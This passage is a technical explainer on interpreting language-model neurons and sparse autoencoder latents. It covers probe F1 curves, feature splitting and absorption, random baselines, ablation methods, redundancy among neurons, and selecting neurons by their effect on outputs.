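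As k grew, log loss on test examples fell along a power law until a kink, after which adding neurons brought no improvement. Probes on neurons generally had lower loss than probes on random directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the kink may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a compound. I would treat that number cautiously, since test loss can also stop improving when the training set is too small to fit more weights.

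### How the curves change with model size

Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people more sparsely, so probes using only a few neurons were more accurate on them. Model size hardly affected how sparsely parts of speech and compound words were represented. For some of the simplest text properties, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations that predict opposite effects. Under the quantization hypothesis, models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, and larger models learn more of them. Even a small model learns parts of speech, which come early in that order. Some facts and contexts get their own neuron only in a larger model, which raises F1 at k = 1.

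The other explanation is neuron splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may instead have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. Detecting capital letters is then an example of the union case, so the probe's F1 at k = 1 falls even though the model's representation has become more detailed. The researchers propose testing this by predicting the small model's neuron from a sum of a few neurons in the larger model.

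Larger models could also score higher at k = 1 simply because they have more neurons to choose from. The best neuron in Pythia 6.9B comes from a pool over 40 times larger than in Pythia 70M. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a larger pool should have raised scores for all kinds of feature.

### Jumps in F1 in learned dictionaries

The same curves are useful for sparse autoencoders, where k counts latents instead of neurons. *A is for Absorption* uses them to detect feature splitting, in which two or more latents divide up a feature that a smaller autoencoder would represent with one. On the first-letter task, k ran from 1 to 15. In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, F1 for the letter L jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, while F1 for N stayed nearly flat. One L latent activated on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and the other on tokens starting with uppercase "L".

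The researchers count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold after inspecting cases like L, where real splits produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. By the union formula, if two latents raise no false alarms and together cover every case, a jump of that size means that the second latent covers about 10% to 18% of cases. If it covered less than about 6%, the jump would fall below the threshold. Both unions and intersections can produce jumps above the threshold, so readers still need to check what activates the latents, as the researchers did for L.

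Small gaps matter because of a related problem, feature absorption. One latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead and also carried the "starts with S" information. This lets the autoencoder represent "short" with one active latent instead of two. If latents for many words have absorbed a feature in this way, each latent added to the probe recovers only a few missed cases. Accuracy then rises slowly with k, much as it would for a diffuse signal, even though each latent is quite specific.

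Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) still use these measures in *Tree SAE*. They trained autoencoders in which a "child" latent can activate only when its assigned "parent" does. On GPT-2 small, these autoencoders had less splitting and absorption than a standard design. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which is the pattern of a union.

### The best of many random units

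A high score at k = 1 could also come from having a great many units to choose from. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent activates, and its decoder gives each latent a direction for reconstructing the model's activations. One variant had a random, frozen decoder, and another had a random, frozen encoder. In a third, the decoder could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

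The table gives probe accuracy for one autoencoder design with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The tasks include identifying languages, professions and news topics, and chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Autoencoder | Layer 12, k = 1 | Layer 12, k = 5 | Layer 19, k = 1 | Layer 19, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
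| Decoder kept near random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

At layer 12, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over chance at k = 1. Across Korznikov and colleagues' models and layers, the trained version was significantly better at k = 1 in 21 of 30 comparisons, and the gaps at layer 19 are substantial. Their description of the frozen versions as matching the trained ones is therefore too strong, but most of the score at k = 1 did not require a fully learned dictionary.

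The reason is easiest to see for the frozen encoder. Suppose that a concept corresponds to one direction in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with it, but the best of 73,728 random directions has about 0.09. A held-out test set does not remove this advantage, because the best direction also correlates with the concept on new data, even though the two are aligned only by chance.

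The same concern applies to neurons, since a layer has thousands of them. A fair baseline is the best of an equally large set of random directions. The compound-word experiment used this kind of baseline, and the neurons outperformed it. For the full set of features, Gurnee and colleagues used a weaker baseline of k random combinations of neurons, which were not selected from a larger set.

### Comparisons on 113 tasks

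If the latents of an autoencoder correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe on a few of them might outperform an ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations, especially when labelled data are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The ordinary probes included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

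To avoid choosing methods by their test results, the researchers selected the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on test data. They did this both with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC was slightly lower than when those probes were excluded. Autoencoder probes also had no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They improved with larger values of k, so for many tasks a handful of latents missed useful information.

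A single latent could score well without detecting the intended feature. One distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Another detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. This latent was specific to the English phrase, which the original test set could not have revealed.

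Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare neurons with transcoders at k = 1. Neurons had the higher mean AUC in all eight models, by margins ranging from 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) to 0.071 on Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780). The researchers picked the best layer for both kinds of unit using test scores, so the absolute numbers are somewhat too high. The number of candidate units cannot explain the neurons' lead, because there were more transcoder units to choose from in every case. Transcoders did consistently better on one kind of task, detecting two-word phrases.

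## Testing what a neuron found by a probe does

A high F1 at k = 1 leaves open what else activates a neuron and whether the model uses it. We can find out what else activates the neuron by recording its activations on a much wider range of text. To find out whether the model uses it, we have to change its activation and see what happens to the output.

### Counting activations in ordinary text

An invented example shows how the neuron for arXiv paper titles could score well even though most of its activations were on section titles. Suppose a million tokens of text include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,500 from section titles, and a neuron activates on all of these and nothing else. A probing dataset with the 1,000 paper title tokens and 3,000 random other tokens will contain only four or five section title tokens. The neuron's precision is above 0.99 on this dataset, but only 40% of its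 activations in the full text are on paper titles. Gurnee and colleagues found the discrepancy by comparing raw counts of activations instead of the distribution within each class.

The common shortcut of reading only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. One polysemantic neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M activates for many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 passages could easily have thought the neuron had one narrow purpose.

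Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this problem more systematically. They showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, then asked which of the two neurons a new excerpt activated. When all the excerpts came from the neurons' strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, neurons scored noticeably worse than transcoder features. This is a reason to sample weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

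### Averages for each token

Another check is to compute a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. Most activated for almost anything to do with the sport, including the names of its players. The apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. The probing dataset could not have shown this, because its negative examples were athletes from the other sports.

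The same method supported the researchers' interpretation of context neurons, which are active across most tokens of one kind of text. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, but one neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B activates on "return" only in Go code. Recording activations on every token also confirmed that the French neuron responds to more than French nouns.

Even these neurons have exceptions. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, and the French neuron activates on French names in text that is not in French. The researchers think the context neurons are monosemantic, but note that this is hard to prove. A neuron might also respond to a feature that occurs once in many millions of tokens. A random sample would probably miss that feature, so someone has to look for it in text where they don't expect the neuron to be active.

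### Precision and recall as clues

High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the probed feature, although a polysemantic neuron would give the same result. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower.

Gurnee and colleagues found an example of each in Pythia 6.9B. A neuron in layer 8 activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. A neuron in layer 9 had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It activated on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, so the probe's label would have described both poorly.

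### A check on 1,500 phrases

The mean AUC of 0.988 that Shabalin and Piotrowski report for neurons on two-word phrases probably comes from probes that used several neurons. In their layer-by-layer results for Gemma 3 4B, one-neuron probes averaged 0.85 to 0.89 and eight-neuron probes averaged 0.98 to 0.99. For each phrase, the researchers then took the best single unit and looked at the text that activated it most strongly.

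| Model | Neurons: text contains the phrase | Transcoder features: text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

The match rate also depended on the transcoder. A second transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had a similar AUC, but its features matched the phrase in only 2.6% of cases. Neurons matched more often, in 20.1% of cases, in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only some groups on each token.

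A match rate near zero means that almost none of the neurons are dedicated to their phrase, though they may still help represent it. The three neurons that jointly identify "social security" in Pythia 1B would also fail this check, because each can activate more strongly for unrelated phrases.

### Reading a neuron's output weights

The weights a neuron uses to write to the residual stream give a first clue to its effect on the model. The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, so multiplying the neuron's weights by this matrix shows which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely.

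Gurnee and colleagues tried this on neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lowered those of most lowercase ones. But "amazon" and "wordpress" were among the lowercase tokens with the largest increases, which suggests that these neurons also help the model write web addresses after a full stop.

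This calculation needs no text, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. It also doesn't measure how much worse the model's predictions would get without the neuron.

### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation at a constant value and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some reference text, which removes the variation but preserves any constant contribution that later layers rely on. Researchers usually measure the effect by the increase in the model's loss. The loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token.

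Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these choices are points on a single scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt with the feature, a′ its activation on a matched prompt without it, and v the value that the researcher imposes. The dose is

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The formula gives +1 if v equals a, which changes nothing, and −1 if v equals a′, which makes the neuron behave as if the feature were absent. A value of 0 means the neuron is halfway between the two. The table applies the formula to three invented neurons.

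| | With the feature | Without the feature | Dose from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.14 |
| Neuron Q | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Neuron R | 3.0 | 2.0 | −5 |

Zero ablation does roughly what we want for P. It goes only halfway for Q, which could exist in a model with gated layers. It sets R to a value far from its normal range, so any damage might have nothing to do with the feature. Fixing each neuron at its average on text without the feature would give a dose of about −1 in all three cases.

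Gurnee and colleagues tested context neurons with zero ablation. Ablating one neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. Ablating context neurons mostly affected the relevant kind of text and left other text nearly unchanged. This is much better evidence that the model uses a neuron than a high F1 is. In Pythia 6.9B, though, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single one may matter less.

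The researchers also ablated the neurons they had linked to a person's gender and occupation, and to whether the person was alive. They prompted the model with a few worked examples and asked it to classify people, but ablating individual neurons had very little effect. They suggest that the model may have computed these facts in an earlier layer, so that these neurons only respond to them, or that other neurons may carry the same information.

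### The German neurons of Pythia 70M

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied how detection and use develop during training. They trained a separate probe on each neuron in saved checkpoints of Pythia 70M, using 10,000 activations from German text and 10,000 from English text. Because all the negative examples were English, the probes could not distinguish a neuron that responds to German from one that responds to non-English text in general.

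At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Most did so around checkpoint 10, when the model was rapidly learning to predict both languages, but no longer did by about checkpoint 15. When the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation on English text, they found no noticeable change in the loss on either language for most of the 229.

Neuron 669 in layer 3 was the main exception. Its F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. A probe at checkpoint 20 would therefore have found a neuron that detected German very well but had little effect on the model's loss on German text.

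To see how the model came to use the neuron, Quirke and colleagues separated two kinds of effect. A neuron's direct effect is its contribution to the output through the residual stream, bypassing all later layers. Its indirect effect passes through those layers. They measured the two as follows:

- For the direct effect, run the model normally and save the activations of all later layers. Then ablate the neuron and run the model again, with the later layers held at their saved values.
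- For the indirect effect, ablate the neuron, run the model and save the later activations. Then restore the neuron and run the model again, with the later layers held at the values from the ablated run.

Neuron 669 directly raised the scores of common German tokens while hardly changing those of common English ones. It also acted indirectly through neurons in later layers that recognise and continue common German sequences only when neuron 669 is active. Ablating the neuron in the trained model more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token German sequences. The researchers had chosen these sequences because they depended heavily on the neuron, so the figure does not describe German text in general.

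The model could already predict these sequences around checkpoint 10, when ablating neuron 669 made almost no difference. It gradually came to depend on the neuron, though its predictions improved only marginally as it did. Quirke and colleagues do not know why, but they speculate that the dependence reduces interference by preventing the later neurons from activating on text that only resembles German. A large ablation effect shows that a trained model depends on a neuron, but the model might still have been able to learn the same ability without it.

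### Why a null result is weak evidence

A model may still use a neuron even when ablating it has no effect. This applies to most of the 229 German neurons, because the model had so many detectors at once that it may have been able to do without any one of them.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give a clear example of redundancy. They found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. To study these six neurons in isolation, they first zeroed almost all the other neurons in the same six layers.

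| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neurons in the group would all look irrelevant if tested one at a time. Yet keeping the strongest one without the other five lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing six random neurons from the intact model had almost no effect, so the damage is not simply due to the number of neurons removed. Redundancy varies between groups. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

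Sparse probing can easily miss this kind of group because the six neurons are in six different layers and each probe covers only one layer. Even within a layer, the smallest adequate set of neurons need not include one that duplicates another. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding all the relevant neurons requires removing those already found and probing again.

Later layers can also offset the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating whole layers of a 32-layer model had a much smaller total effect than it would have had if later layers had not responded. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this response is already present before the ablation. In four models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict, and some later units pushed in the opposite direction in proportion to the strength of those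 neurons. Suppose a neuron adds 5 points to the correct answer's lead and a later unit responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the lead falls by only 3, which understates the neuron's own contribution.

Finally, the imposed value may be too mild. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried to switch off groups of language-specific neurons, but setting them to zero did not have the required effect, so it used −1 in Llama 3.1 8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo.

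### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing neurons with a stronger intervention in multilingual BERT to separate the information a model encodes from the information it uses. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the model's hidden state, so the results may not apply exactly to MLP neurons.

Besides setting coordinates to zero, they shifted them from the average for one grammatical value towards the average for another:

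new h_j = h_j + α_j (average of h_j for the new value − average of h_j for the old value)

The multiplier α_j was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A successful shift would change only the chosen attribute of the word, such as turning "makes" into "made" for tense.

One experiment on Spanish gender in layer 2 used the 50 coordinates with the largest mean differences. Zeroing them produced errors in 1% of predictions and no intended changes. Shifting them produced errors in 49% of predictions, including the intended change of gender in 37%. A researcher who had only zeroed the coordinates would have concluded that the model didn't use them.

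Shifting a coordinate by eight times the average difference is drastic, because it takes the coordinate well outside its normal range. The shift also caused unintended errors in 12% of predictions. But shifting the coordinates ranked lowest for gender had no effect on the output, so the result does not come merely from disturbing the model. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to gender information in these 50 coordinates, but it is weaker evidence of how much those layers rely on that information in ordinary use.

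Antverg and Belinkov found that ranking by mean difference usually did worse than the other two rankings in probing, but when they intervened on the model, it produced more of the intended changes with fewer coordinates in most cases.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

An alternative is to choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output from the start. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Each neuron's score is

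score_j = (a_j on the original prompt − a_j on its partner) × (slope of m with respect to a_j)

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the neuron's score is 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all neurons at once. To get more reliable slopes, Arora and colleagues replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations in that pass. They then tested the selected neurons on the original model in two ways:

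- Faithfulness: keep the selected neurons and fix all the others at their averages. A score of 1 means that m is as large as in the full model.
- Completeness: fix only the selected neurons at their averages. A score of 0 means that this does as much damage as ablating everything.

A circuit of about 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons was enough to control its choice of verb form, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

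Changing a single neuron's activation can also change a model's answer. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers multiplied one neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, at least one of these values changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

This method needs a specific output to measure, while a probe needs a labelled property of the input. The scores are also only estimates. Shilov and colleagues tested a simpler score of the same kind on neurons in one layer that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons included 17 of the 28 neurons known for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A neuron selected for its effect still needs the checks on a wide range of text before anyone can say what it represents.

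### What each test supports

1. **High F1 on unseen examples:** the neuron distinguishes these positives from these negatives.
2. **Raw counts, averages for each token and samples across the activation range:** the neuron responds mainly to this feature in the kinds of text examined. Rare exceptions remain possible.
3. **Output weights:** when active, the neuron directly makes these tokens more or less likely.
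4. **Ablation that damages predictions on text with the feature but not elsewhere:** the model depends on the neuron for that text. Separating direct from indirect effects shows whether later layers are involved.
5. **Ablation with no effect:** the model can manage without this neuron under this intervention. Before concluding more, ablate groups of similar neurons and try other values.
6. **A shift that produces the intended change:** later layers can respond to the feature through these neurons, at least at that strength.
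7. **High faithfulness and a completeness score near zero:** the selected neurons account for most of what the model's neurons contribute to this behaviour on the prompts tested.
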